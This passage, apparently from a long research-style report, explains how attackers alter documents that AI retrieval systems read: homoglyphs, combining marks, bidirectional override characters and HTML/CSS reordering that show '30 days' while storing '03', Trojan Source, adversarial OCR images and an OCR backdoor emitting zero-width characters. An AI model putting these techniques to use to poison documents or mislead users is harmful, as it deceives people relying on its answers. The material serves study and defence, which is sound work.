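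Checks for look-alike characters can also flag ordinary Cyrillic text. The Russian word сор, meaning litter, looks like the English "cop" but is correctly written in Cyrillic letters. The Unicode Consortium warns that comparing words against its list of look-alike characters will flag many legitimate strings in both alphabets. It suggests considering the context. Its example is a Cyrillic imitation of "circle", which would be normal in a web address ending in the Cyrillic .рф but suspicious in one ending in .com.

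### Hiding who wrote a text

Anonymous writers can use homoglyphs to hide from stylometry, which identifies the author of a text from statistical habits, such as how often the writer uses "the" and "for". A program that counts words will treat "thе" with a Cyrillic е as a different word from "the", so the substitution hides how often the writer uses "the".

Dilworth tested how many words a writer would have to alter to disguise authorship, using the eight-word sentence "Privacy for the weak, transparency for the powerful." The versions ranged from no altered words to all eight, with one homoglyph in each altered word. An authorship-verification function in stylo, a software package for stylometry, then scored whether each version had the same author as the original. Altering one or two words wasn't enough. Three words, or 37.5%, appeared to be the threshold, and altering more than four brought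 little further benefit. Swapping vowels worked about as well as swapping consonants, whereas Wolff and Wolff had earlier found vowels more effective against detectors of machine-written text.

Dilworth estimates that a 101-word text would need about 38 altered words. A single sentence is too little evidence for that estimate, because stylometry normally works with much longer texts, where word frequencies are more stable and the threshold could be quite different.

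*Occluded Oculus*, a follow-up in July 2026, used a full essay, Eric Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*. Dilworth made 15 altered versions using every combination of four methods: translating the text through other languages and back, paraphrasing it, having a language model rewrite it in an invented person's voice, and "injection". Another function in stylo then attributed each version to one of three authors, based on eight texts by Hughes and two other writers. It attributed all seven versions without injection to Hughes and all eight with injection to Timothy May.

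Two features of the experiment weaken the result as evidence about homoglyphs. The injection combined homoglyphs with zero-width characters and British spellings, so their separate effect is unknown. The eight comparison texts also included the original manifesto, which made the versions without injection easier to attribute correctly.

Stylo's distances also suggest that injection moved the manifesto far from all the comparison texts, including May's, which happened to be the closest. With injection alone, the manifesto was 2.67 from May's text and 3.59 from the farthest text, which appears to have been its own original. The version that had only been translated was 0.43 from that original.

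Dilworth acknowledges that texts altered by injection resemble one another, so an investigator may not learn who wrote one but can tell that the writer was hiding something. Software can also remove the injected characters, and they may make the text harder to use with a screen reader.

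## Diacritics and combining marks

An attacker can also keep the Latin e in "Refunds" and add a mark to it, such as a dot below ("Rẹfunds"). Such marks are called diacritics, and they include French accents and the double dots in German. Unicode can store a diacritic as a combining mark, a separate code point that software draws on the preceding character. That character can be anything, even a digit or a letter that no language accents.

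Readers can usually see a diacritic, whereas zero-width characters and close homoglyphs leave the page looking the same. An attack that uses diacritics therefore depends on the reader overlooking the marks or mistaking them for dust or printing faults. One exception is U+034F, the combining grapheme joiner, which appears among the accents in Unicode's code charts but has no visible shape.

### Two ways to store an accented letter

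The é in "résumé" can be either a single code point or an e with a combining accent, and the Unicode Consortium says programs should always treat the two as equal. An easy way to do this is to normalize all text to the same form, either NFD or NFC. NFD splits accented letters into a base letter and its marks, and puts the marks in a fixed order. NFC does the same and then rejoins the letter and its marks wherever Unicode has a single code point for the combination.

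| Letter | NFD | NFC |
|---|---|---|
| é | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 |
| ẹ | U+0065 U+0323 | U+1EB9 |
| ệ | U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | U+1EC7 |
| f with a dot below | U+0066 U+0323 | U+0066 U+0323 |

The fixed order matters for letters with more than one mark, such as the ệ in "Việt Nam". Software can store that letter in five ways: as one code point, as ê plus a dot, as ẹ plus a circumflex, or as a plain e with the two marks in either order. NFC turns all five into U+1EC7. Unicode has no single code point for an f with a dot below, so NFC leaves that combination as two code points.

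NFC, NFD and NFKC all preserve diacritics. Under Unicode's rules, "Refunds" and "Rẹfunds" are different texts, just as "resume" and "résumé" are. NFD separates the marks from their letters, which makes them easy for a program to delete, but deleting them is an additional step and damages text in many languages.

### One mark on "Refunds"

A dot below the e adds one code point, which NFC then merges with the letter:

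| | Code points in "Refunds" | ByT5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | U+0052 U+0065 U+0066 U+0075 U+006E U+0064 U+0073 | 7 |
| With a combining dot | U+0052 U+0065 U+0323 U+0066 U+0075 U+006E U+0064 U+0073 | 9 |
| With the dot, after NFC | U+0052 U+1EB9 U+0066 U+0075 U+006E U+0064 U+0073 | 9 |

The two altered versions look the same, but software may handle them differently. Before building tokens, the tokenizer of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) splits text wherever letters meet other characters. Unicode doesn't class a combining mark as a letter, so the tokenizer splits the word into "Re", the mark and "funds", and no token can cross those splits. After NFC, the ẹ counts as a letter, so the word stays whole at this stage.

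By default, scikit-learn splits "rẹfunds" into "re" and "funds" when the dot is a separate code point, but keeps it as one word after NFC normalization. A search for "refunds" misses both versions, while a search for "funds" finds the unnormalized one.

Altıntaş and colleagues list the tokens for a Turkish word with a marked letter, "ineğin" ("the cow's"). GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into "ine", "ğ" and "in", while the tokenizer of Google's multilingual BERT replaces the whole word with one unknown token. If GPT-4o's tokenizer treats ẹ the same way and has a token for "funds", the altered word becomes:

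R + ẹ + funds

Ten of the 14 tokenizers in that study don't normalize text at all, so a model may receive different tokens for the two encodings of ẹ. Some other tokenizers strip accents, which undoes the attack.

### Several marks on each letter

An attacker can also put several marks on every letter. Pajola's toolkit has a "heavy" variant of the diacritics technique, presumably of this kind. With a dot below (U+0323) and a circumflex (U+0302) on each letter, "Refunds" looks like this:

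Ṛ̂ệf̣̂ụ̂ṇ̂ḍ̂ṣ̂

The word grows from seven code points to 21, and from seven ByT5 tokens to 35. NFC reduces the 21 code points to 14 without removing any mark. The e and its marks become the single code point ệ, the f keeps both marks as separate code points, and each of the other five letters combines only with its dot.

A person can still read a heavily marked word but will notice the marks. Heavy marking is therefore more useful in a document that nobody looks at before the system indexes it, though a single dot might get past a reviewer.

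### An attack on OCR as a defence

As a general defence against altered text, *Bad Characters* proposed rendering the text as an image, reading the image with OCR, and giving the result to the model. Combining marks survive this process because, unlike invisible characters, they appear in the image. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an attacker could use them to defeat the defence.

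The researchers counted 256 combining marks in Unicode and used the 73 that Microsoft's Arial Unicode font could draw. As in *Bad Characters*, a search algorithm used only the output of the system under attack to find the most damaging changes. Here it could add up to five marks per text, each after any character, including a space, where the mark can look like stray punctuation. The researchers generated 500 texts for each limit from zero to five marks.

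They attacked Microsoft's OCR model TrOCR on its own, then two systems that used it as a defence: an English-to-French translator from Facebook's FairSeq toolkit and an IBM toxic comment classifier. They also attacked a German-to-English translator that works directly from images of text, and a question-answering system built on Google's CANINE, which reads code points without a fixed vocabulary.

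| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR alone | Edit distance (lower is better) | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR, then FairSeq translator | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| TrOCR, then IBM toxicity classifier | Percentage correct | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| Translator working from images | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE question answering | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

Edit distance counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The other scores have a maximum of 100. The chrF score measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, and F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

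All five systems got worse as the number of marks increased. Two marks were enough to push the toxicity classifier below 50%, the researchers' figure for random guessing. A score well below chance is possible because the search algorithm was designed to find wrong answers.

The distance of 12 means that TrOCR misread letters too. Copying all the marks correctly would have left its output five characters from the clean sentence, and ignoring them would have left it five characters from the marked one. OCR therefore can't serve as a general defence against altered characters, though it still works against invisible ones. Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), still lists OCR among the defences against the techniques in *Bad Characters*.

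The attack also works on printed documents. The researchers describe a legal team that adds marks to documents it must give its opponents in print. The opponents can read the pages but can't reliably search the text after scanning them.

The question-answering result was the worst of the five, and that task is the closest to RAG, where a model looks for an answer in a passage. But the systems all date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The attacker could also query each system repeatedly to find the most damaging marks, which someone who only supplies a document usually can't do. The study doesn't report how much damage randomly placed marks would have done. Five marks are also a lot for a short text such as the refund sentence, where they would fall on about one character in six.

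### Could people still read the text?

Boucher and colleagues surveyed 200 people with at least a US high-school education through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers discarded six identical, low-quality responses, which left 194.

The participants first retyped five short sentences without the marks. The researchers report accuracy of 93.3% to 97.9%, though they give this range for three sentences rather than five. In most errors, participants typed a similar word, such as "tube" for "tub".

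The participants then judged whether 12 marked sentences were toxic. The classifier with the OCR defence had labelled six of these correctly and six incorrectly. For 11 of the sentences, between 93.3% and 99.5% of participants answered correctly. For the twelfth, "this band sucks anyways", 80.4% did, probably because people disagree about whether it is toxic rather than because they couldn't read it. The researchers don't give results for the same sentences without marks, so the survey can't show whether the marks affected participants' accuracy.

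The survey supports the claim that people can read marked text, but it doesn't show that they overlook the marks. The instructions for the retyping task described the marks and gave an example of a marked sentence with its plain version. Someone reviewing a supplier's contract might read "Rẹfunds" correctly and still ask why there is a dot under the e.

### Later tests on language models

Altıntaş and colleagues tested their 14 models on English questions with diacritics throughout, in a style that turns "Python" into "Pÿthøñ". The questions asked for easy facts, such as the capital of France, and each had four answer choices. The models lost 60% of their accuracy on average. They had answered about 95% of the plain English questions correctly, so this loss would leave them at about 38%, compared with 25% for guessing.

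The results also show that normalization helps little against diacritics. The model whose tokenizer applies NFKC lost 63% of its accuracy on text with diacritics, and the three models whose tokenizers apply NFC or NFD lost 58% to 66%. NFKC did help on text in full-width letters and similar styles, which it undoes. On that text, the model with NFKC lost only 9% of its accuracy, while the others lost 58% to 67%.

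These models were small, at about a billion parameters each, and the marks appeared throughout the text, so the losses are weak evidence of how a larger model would process one dotted e in an otherwise clean passage.

### When a mark carries meaning

English rarely depends on diacritics. Many people write "résumé" without accents, and readers use context to distinguish it from the verb "resume". Vietnamese uses marks to distinguish vowels and tones: *ma* is a ghost, *má* is a mother, *mà* means "but" and *mạ* is a rice seedling. An extra mark on a Vietnamese word would often produce a different word or an obvious misspelling, so readers would be more likely to notice it. Software also can't treat a marked letter as suspicious in itself, because the ẹ that is out of place in "Rẹfunds" is correct in *mẹ*, another Vietnamese word for mother.

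Attackers can also replace one accent with another. Italian writers often confuse é and è, so a reader would probably take the wrong one for an ordinary mistake. In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, this change made models lose only 10% of their accuracy on average.

The same study reports a 49% loss for Chinese questions written in pinyin (the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters) with tone marks. The researchers attribute this to the marks, but they compare against questions in Chinese characters, so the loss also includes any effect of changing the script. Pinyin without tone marks led to a larger loss, 60%, so the marks may have helped the models distinguish words that would otherwise look the same.

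Added marks are harder to recognize as an attack in Farsi. Farsi writers normally leave out the marks for short vowels, but text that includes them is still correct. The 14 models lost an average of 41% of their accuracy when these marks were added. Marks also reduced the accuracy of models that other developers had trained for much longer. On the Farsi and Chinese tests combined, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B lost 23% and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B lost 47%. An attacker could add the correct vowel marks to a Farsi returns policy without creating a spelling mistake for a reviewer to question.

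## Bidirectional reordering

An attacker can also keep every letter and digit of the refund sentence but store some of them in a different order from the one shown on the page. To do this, the attacker uses bidirectional controls, which are invisible characters that set the direction in which software displays text.

### Why mixed text needs rules

Unicode text is stored in logical order, roughly the order in which people type it. In English this matches the visual order, the order of characters on the page from left to right. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so the first letter in the file appears furthest to the right. But numbers and English names within Hebrew and Arabic text run from left to right. A Hebrew returns policy that mentions 30 days therefore mixes two directions, even if it contains no English.

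Without shared rules, two programs could display the same text in different orders. Punctuation often ends up in the wrong place. When an English sentence quotes a Hebrew exclamation, the exclamation mark belongs at the left end of the quotation, where the Hebrew ends. But the mark has no direction of its own and sits between a Hebrew letter and English text, so software may put it at the right end.

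The Unicode Consortium (2025) sets out the rules in the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, also known as UAX #9.

### How the algorithm orders a line

The algorithm starts from the direction type that Unicode assigns to each character. Latin and Cyrillic letters are strongly left-to-right, and Hebrew and Arabic letters are strongly right-to-left. Ordinary digits have a weak type. They run left to right within a number, but the number's place in the line depends on the surrounding text. Spaces and most punctuation marks are neutral and usually take the direction of their neighbours.

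Software then gives each character an embedding level, a number that shows how deeply text in one direction is nested inside text in the other. Text at even levels runs left to right, and text at odd levels runs right to left. In an English paragraph, the English is at level 0, a Hebrew phrase is at level 1, and a number inside that phrase is at level 2.

To produce the visual order, the software reverses parts of each line, starting with the highest level and ending with the lowest odd one. At each step it reverses every unbroken run of characters at that level or higher. The Consortium's examples use capital letters to stand for Hebrew or Arabic, and the same convention works for a Hebrew version of "within 30 days":

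| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Logical order | WITHIN 30 DAYS |
| After reversing level 2 | WITHIN 03 DAYS |
| After reversing levels 1 and 2 together | SYAD 30 NIHTIW |

A Hebrew reader starts at the right and reads "WITHIN 30 DAYS". The software has reversed the digits twice, which restores their original order.

Unicode also has 12 invisible controls for text that these rules would display wrongly. Three of them are marks that behave like an invisible letter with a direction. For example, a right-to-left mark after the exclamation mark in the Hebrew quotation moves it to the correct end. The other nine open or close a stretch of text. The right-to-left versions are:

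| Kind | Opened by | Closed by | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | U+202B | U+202C | Sets the direction of the stretch, but characters keep their own types |
| Override | U+202E | U+202C | Makes every character in the stretch count as a right-to-left letter |
| Isolate | U+2067 | U+2069 | Works like an embedding, but can't affect the order of the text outside |

The Consortium abbreviates U+202C as PDF, for "pop directional formatting", which has nothing to do with the file format.

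Unicode later added a third kind, isolates, because embeddings often disturb the text around them. If an English sentence gives a Hebrew book title and then a price, an embedding around the title can make the price appear on the wrong side of it, which an isolate prevents.

Overrides have few ordinary uses. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a part number that mixes English letters, Hebrew letters and digits, but it advises writers to avoid overrides wherever possible because of the security risk. A right-to-left override in an English returns policy is therefore suspicious, unlike a non-joiner in Persian text or an accent in Vietnamese text.

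### Storing "30" as "03"

To alter the refund sentence, an attacker swaps the two digits in the file and puts an override around them:

| | Code points for the number | A person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Before | U+0033 U+0030 | 30 |
| After | U+202E U+0030 U+0033 U+202C | 30 |

The sentence grows from 32 code points to 34. The display software processes it as follows:

1. The first letter, R, is left-to-right, so the paragraph starts at level 0.
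2. At U+202E, the level rises to 1 and the override begins.
3. The 0 and the 3 receive level 1, and the software treats them as right-to-left letters instead of digits.
4. At U+202C, the override ends and the level returns to 0, so "days" keeps its normal order.
5. The software reverses the only run at level 1, which turns "03" into "30".

The page shows "Refunds are paid within 30 days.", while the digits in the file are still "03".

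An embedding or an isolate wouldn't have this effect, because the 0 and the 3 would keep their type as digits. The algorithm would then raise them to level 2 and reverse them twice:

| In the file | Level of the digits | Reversals | A person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, no controls | 0 | None | 30 |
| 03 in a right-to-left embedding or isolate | 2 | Two | 03 |
| 03 in a right-to-left override | 1 | One | 30 |

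Many cleaning tools delete invisible characters. This repairs a word broken up by zero-width spaces, because the remaining letters are in the right order. But if bidirectional controls make a stored "03" display as "30", deleting them leaves "Refunds are paid within 03 days.", when the reader saw "30 days". It also removes the only evidence that the digits were displayed in a different order. To recover the 30, software has to work out the display order before it deletes the controls.

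Normalization doesn't help either. NFC and NFKC both keep the controls and leave the digits as they are.

A program can get the wrong number even when it follows the Unicode standard. The Unicode Consortium says that directional controls should affect only the display and that software should ignore them when it compares text or interprets numbers. A program that follows this advice reads "03", which Python's int() function converts to 3.

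### Reversing words and reordering numbers

The same method works on a word. An attacker can write "sdnufeR" in the file and put an override around it, and the page will show "Refunds". The results differ once software has removed the controls:

| | A person reads | Text without the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed word | Refunds are paid within 30 days. | sdnufeR are paid within 30 days. |
| Reordered number | Refunds are paid within 30 days. | Refunds are paid within 03 days. |

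"sdnufeR" is not a word, so a search for "refunds" misses it. Boucher gives a machine translation example in which the question "A black box in your car?" has the letters "la" in "black" reversed in the file, with an override around them. The system produced a long run of the letters c, h and a instead of a French sentence. Anyone who sees such output, or "sdnufeR" in the extracted text, can tell that something is wrong.

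A changed number is harder to notice. The leading zero in "03" looks slightly odd, but forms and dates often contain one. Nothing looks odd when a 14-day limit becomes 41 days or 12 becomes 21. A spelling checker won't flag any of these changes. The words "refunds", "are" and "paid" stay the same, so the customer's question can still match the sentence, and the assistant may then give the wrong number of days.

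Boucher describes a similar risk for payments. The file contains "Please send money to account 1234", but bidirectional control characters make the page show account 2134. If a translation system discards those characters, the translated instruction contains account 1234.

Reordering keeps the same digits, which limits the numbers an attacker can produce. The digits of 30 can become 03 but not 90, and 11 can't change at all. Longer numbers offer more choice. Boucher's algorithm nests controls to produce 2ⁿ⁻¹ different reorderings of a string of n characters, or eight for a four-digit number.

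Reversing long passages is less practical because of line breaks. Software divides a paragraph into lines first and reorders each line separately. Suppose an attacker reverses the whole refund sentence and the page is too narrow to fit it on one line. The start of the reversed text, which holds the end of the sentence, goes on the first line, and the page might read:

within 30 days.
Refunds are paid

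A number has no space at which the line could break, so it avoids this problem.

Reordering depends on the program that displays the text, because programs handle some sequences of bidirectional control characters differently. Unlike homoglyphs, it doesn't depend on the font.

Little is known about how much the reordering itself confuses language models. In *Bad Characters*, each reordering added ten control characters, whereas the refund example needs two. The models received both the extra characters and the changed order, so the study's scores can't separate their effects.

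### Reordering with HTML alone

A web page can produce the same display without any control characters. HTML has an element called bdo, for "bidirectional override", which an author can put around the digits:

`Refunds are paid within <bdo dir="rtl">03</bdo> days.`

Markup can make a browser reverse digits, so that text stored as "03 days" appears as "30 days". A data loader that removes the tags and keeps the text between them returns "03 days". Scanning the file for U+202E, the right-to-left override character, does not detect the reversal because the markup causes it without that character.

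Styling can do the same. CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, has two properties that together act as an override:

`direction: rtl; unicode-bidi: bidi-override`

A page can keep its CSS in a separate file. The HTML then contains an ordinary element with "03" inside it, and a loader that reads only the HTML cannot detect that a browser will show "30".

Reordering the digits requires a setting that overrides a character's own direction. On an ordinary element, dir="rtl" works like an isolate and leaves the digits in their original order. Arabic and Hebrew pages use it constantly, so a check that treated every right-to-left setting as an attack would flag most of them.

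Ordinary web authors have a good reason to set text direction with markup, since the Unicode Consortium recommends it over control characters on web pages. The newer edition of the bidirectional algorithm, for version 18 of the standard, keeps this recommendation and the list of equivalent HTML and CSS settings (Unicode Consortium, 2026).

The Consortium also says that software converting a marked-up page to plain text should insert the matching controls to preserve the display order. If a loader did this, its output would contain "03" inside an override, and a later program could still work out that the reader saw "30". However, the Consortium acknowledges that programs don't generally do this. Saving the page as a PDF may change the order again, depending on the software used.

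### Trojan Source

Criminals have used overrides to rearrange the end of a filename, so that a program sent by email looks like a harmless document.

*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed that the same idea works on program code. Programmers review code in the order it appears on a screen, but a compiler, which turns code into a working program, processes it in the order stored in the file. Most programming languages reject control characters in the middle of an instruction but allow them in quoted text and in comments, which are notes that the compiler ignores. An attacker who places control characters there can make part of a comment look like an instruction.

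An example in the C language comes from Trojan Source's *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, the project's website. In C, everything between /* and */ is a comment:

| | Code |
|---|---|
| A reviewer reads | `/* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {` |
| The compiler reads | `/* if (isAdmin) { begin admins only */` |

The reviewer sees a check that the user is an administrator, but the compiler parses that check as part of a comment, so the program treats everyone as an administrator.

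Attackers can use nested isolates to make whole phrases change places while each phrase keeps its internal order. For example, if a policy said that card and cash refunds take "30 and 90 days respectively", an attacker could store the numbers as "90 and 30" and leave the page looking correct. The extracted sentence would be fluent but false, and it would lack the leading zeros that reversing the digits would produce ("03" and "09").

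Boucher and Anderson demonstrated the attack in 12 programming languages. They contacted 19 companies and organisations and gave them 99 days to prepare defences before publication. Nine committed to releasing a fix. By the time the paper appeared at a security conference in 2023, the responses included:

| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Shows a warning and makes the controls visible |
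| Bitbucket, GitLab and Visual Studio Code | Make the controls visible |
| Emacs | Highlights suspicious uses |
| Rust compiler | Reports an error |
| GCC compiler | Warns by default |
| LLVM | Added a check to a separate tool, but no compiler warning, to avoid slowing compilation |
| Java | Made no change to the language, because its team considered this a problem for editors |

Some text editors exposed the trick in tests in October 2021. Sublime Text ignored the bidirectional control characters and showed the code in its stored order, while vim displayed them as visible codes. In other editors, the cursor may jump when someone moves through the altered text with the arrow keys, though Boucher and Anderson doubted that many reviewers would notice.

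The problem now extends to AI agents that write and run code. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that when an agent asks to run a command with administrator rights, the command a person approves may differ from the one shown on the screen.

Boucher and Anderson's preferred defence for code does not work for documents. They suggest that compilers could reject only bidirectional controls that lack a matching closing character, because reordering that ends inside a comment can't affect the instructions outside it. In the refund sentence, the override closes after the second digit, so the file would pass this check with the wrong number in it.

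Even for code, the check flagged many harmless files. GitHub searched more than a billion code submissions from 2021 for unclosed bidirectional controls in comments and quoted text, and found 7,444 matches. Boucher and Anderson judged 98.8% of them false positives, including badly formed text in right-to-left languages and controls at the start of file paths. They suspected that programming tools had inserted most of these by mistake.

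## OCR poisoning

In OCR poisoning, an attacker alters the appearance of text so that OCR misreads it but a person does not. A scanned page with no text layer has no code points to alter, so the attacker has to change the image. For example, a few grey pixels might make OCR read the 3 in "30 days" as an 8. The assistant then receives "Refunds are paid within 80 days", although anyone who opens the page sees "30 days".

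The attack works only if the data loader uses OCR. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a study of hidden instructions in PDF files, notes that many document systems extract the text layer where they can and use OCR otherwise. An attacker can make OCR more likely by submitting the page as an image, which looks like an ordinary scan.

### What the term covers

In OCR poisoning, the attacker changes a document that the RAG system searches and leaves the OCR model alone. The name follows RAG research, where "poisoning" means tampering with the documents that the system searches. In machine learning more broadly, the word usually means tampering with training data.

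| | What is faulty | Cause | What OCR misreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor scan | The page image | Dirt, blur or low resolution | That page, in unpredictable places |
| OCR poisoning | The page image | An attacker's changes to the page | That page, ideally where the attacker chose |
| Tampering with training | The OCR model | An attacker's training examples | Any page with a mark that the model has learned to react to |

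The combining marks that defeated TrOCR also fit the definition, although that attacker added characters rather than editing pixels.

Pajola's toolkit has no OCR attack, even among the features still in development, so it doesn't show how Castagnaro and colleagues carried out the OCR poisoning that hemlock attributes to them. *CrackedPDFs* warns that many reports of OCR exploits have not been peer-reviewed. The most detailed evidence comes from research on OCR itself, some of which predates RAG.

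### How OCR reads a line

Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, finds the blocks of text on a page, cuts them into lines and scales each line to a standard size. Older versions then cut the line into characters and classified each one by features such as loops and crossing strokes. Since version 4, a neural network has read the whole line at once.

The network moves along the line in steps three pixels wide. At each step it gives a probability to every character it knows and to a "blank", which means no new character. Most characters are wider than three pixels, so they usually span several steps. To get the text, the software merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks, so the steps 3, 3, blank, 0, 0 become "30". A blank between two identical characters keeps them from being merged, so 1, 0, blank, 0 becomes "100".

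Many sequences of steps produce the same text. The probability of reading the text t in the image x is the sum over all of them:

p(t | x) = Σₐ Πᵢ yᵢ(aᵢ),

where a is a sequence that reduces to t, and yᵢ(aᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the character aᵢ at step i. The software looks for the text with the highest total.

Suppose that two steps cover the 3 in "30", and that the network is unsure whether it is a 3 or an 8:

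| | Original image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 3 at each step | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Probability of 8 at each step | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Probability of a blank at each step | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total for the reading "3" | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Total for the reading "8" | 0.24 | 0.30 |

A shift of 0.06 at each step is enough to change the digit. These numbers are invented, and a network probably assigns a much higher probability to the correct digit in clean print, so an attacker would need a larger shift.

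How the network reads a letter also depends on the letters around it, because the network passes information along the line. Many newer OCR systems add a language model, which helps choose the reading by favouring likely words. This can repair "Refvnds", since only one common word fits. It helps little with telling "30" from "80" when both fit the sentence equally well. Context can also support a wrong word. If the t in "Refunds are not paid in cash" looks slightly like a w, the system may read "Refunds are now paid in cash", which is just as plausible a sentence.

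### Changing words and numbers in an image

In 2018, Song and Shmatikov, in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, showed that an attacker can choose what Tesseract reads. Their method starts from a clean image x and a false text t′, and searches for an altered image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

c · (−log p(t′ | x′)) + ‖x′ − x‖².

The first term is small when Tesseract is likely to read the false text, and the second is small when the altered image is close to the original. The constant c sets the balance between them. The search requires the network's parameters, which anyone can download for Tesseract. An attacker could therefore prepare the image without access to a company's RAG system, if the company uses the same version of Tesseract.

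They first tried single words, using 120 pairs of opposites with similar spellings, such as "hire" and "fire" or "ascend" and "descend". They rendered each word in 16 styles, using four typefaces in regular, bold, italic and bold italic. On the altered images, Tesseract returned the opposite word in 79% of cases for regular Courier, 88% for regular Times New Roman, and between 90% and 97% for the other 14 styles. On the unaltered images, it had read at least 96% of the words correctly in every style.

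Whole documents came from a public collection of Hillary Clinton's emails. One was a dinner invitation, in which Song and Shmatikov changed a date, a length of time and a name:

| A person reads | Tesseract returns |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, May 19 | Thursday, May 21 |
| 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Terry | Jerry |

They chose a new date that fits the rest of the email. The sender says earlier that he will be in town from May 19 to 21, and if May 19 is a Tuesday, May 21 is a Thursday, so the extracted text contains no sign of the change. In another document, a statement about Afghanistan, two small changes turned an increase in American forces into a decrease.

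These are single worked examples, and the study gives no success rate for dates, numbers or names in whole documents. The invitation is the closest evidence of how the attack might affect the refund sentence, where changing "30" to "80" would be a similar edit. Unlike bidirectional reordering, this attack can produce digits that weren't in the original number, such as the extra 0 in "50 minutes".

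Song and Shmatikov also fed Tesseract's output to text classifiers. They chose 250 short film reviews that a sentiment classifier had labelled correctly and for which they had already found word changes that would mislead it. After they put those changes into the images of the reviews, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. For 250 longer reviews and a different classifier, it fell from 100% to 0%.

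Those scores are weak evidence about RAG. Reversing the classifier's output with high confidence meant changing about 30% of the words in the short reviews on average, and the result didn't have to make sense. In one review, "the pantheon of the best of the Swashbucklers" became "the pantheon of too mess too the Swashbucklers". A customer who saw that in an answer would suspect an error. In the longer reviews, only 1% to 2% of the words had to change.

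### Why the attack is hard to carry out

The altered images worked only on the system they were made for. They failed on older versions of Tesseract, which read one character at a time, and on OCRopus, which also uses a neural network but first converts every pixel to black or white. That conversion removed almost all the changes.

An attacker can't reuse an altered word in another document, because how the network reads it depends on the surrounding text. A change that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally". The attacker has to compute the change again for each line.

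Printing and scanning blur small changes to an image of text. Song and Shmatikov got OCR to read one printed and scanned word, "superiority", as "inferiority", but this took about five times as much alteration as the digital version, and the word looked much noisier. Tesseract often returns nothing for a noisy image, so most such attempts would fail. The easiest option for an attacker is therefore a file that is never printed, such as a PDF made of page images.

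Some of these obstacles matter less to an attacker who only wants to hide the refund sentence. Song and Shmatikov counted a word as a success only if Tesseract returned exactly the false word they had chosen, but any misreading or empty result would keep "Refunds" out of a search index. Their study didn't measure how reliably an attacker could do this on an unknown OCR system.

They also measured how visible the changes were by comparing pixels, but did not ask readers whether they noticed anything. A later attack by Chen and Xu misled OCR with a watermark, which readers could mistake for an ordinary one.

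All the success rates come from an early release of Tesseract 4, so they are weak evidence about the OCR in a current RAG system. The images failed on other systems, which suggests that an attacker would at least need to know which OCR software a company runs.

### A backdoor that adds invisible characters

An attacker who can tamper with the OCR model doesn't need to compute a new change for each line. In *Invisible Threats*, Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023) trained OCR models with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular mark. When a small patch of pixels appears on or beside the letter "a", the model returns the "a" followed by a zero-width character. Two of the researchers, Pajola and Conti, had devised the Zero-Width attack two years earlier.

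The backdoor undermines an assumption that makes OCR attractive as a defence, that text read from an image can't contain invisible characters. With a patch at every a, the refund sentence would come out as:

Refunds a·re pa·id within 30 da·ys.

Each dot stands for a zero-width character. A word search would still find "Refunds" because it has no "a", but it could miss "paid". A person comparing the output with the page would see no difference.

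The researchers used Calamari, an open-source OCR system, and 5,000 images of sentences from Shakespeare in more than 100 fonts. They placed grey or coloured patches either over the letter or to its right in 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the training images. They trained three models for each combination, 60 in total. Patches beside the letter worked better than patches over it. Italic fonts were more vulnerable than bold ones, probably because thick strokes obscure the patch.

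The abstract says that the attacked models output invisible characters for around 90% of the altered images, but the score behind that figure is an average of two measurements:

score = (percentage of patches recognized + 100 − percentage of character errors) / 2.

A model with no backdoor scores close to 50%, because it reads the letters well but recognizes no patches. A score of 90% means that a model recognized 80% of the patches if it read every letter correctly, and more than 80% if it misread some.

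The attacker here has to supply the OCR model or some of its training data. Conti and colleagues consider this realistic because developers download ready-made models from sites such as Hugging Face. Still, a supplier who submits a contract has much less access than this. Conti and colleagues also group Song and Shmatikov's attack with OCR backdoors, but that attack left Tesseract unchanged.

### What misread text does to a RAG system

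Neither of these attacks was tested on a RAG system. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025) provides the best evidence of how OCR errors affect these systems. Its benchmark, OHRBench, measures the damage from natural and simulated errors, none of them chosen by an attacker.

The benchmark has 8,561 page images from 1,261 PDF files, including textbooks, contracts, financial reports, newspapers and manuals. Some are scanned, handwritten or historical. GPT-4o wrote 15,317 questions about the pages, and the researchers kept 8,498 after automatic and manual checks. They also had people correct a transcript of each page, to compare a RAG system using OCR output with the same system using accurate text.

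They tested retrieval with BM25, a standard method of sparse retrieval, and BGE-M3, a dense one. The retrieval score measures how much of the passage containing the answer appears in the two best chunks. They scored answers by F1, the measure of shared words, once with the right page supplied, to isolate the language model, and once with whatever the search had found. The table gives averages over both retrieval methods and two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B:

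| Source of the text | Edit distance per character | Retrieval | Answers, right page supplied | Answers, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected transcript | – | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.18 | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 0.24 | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
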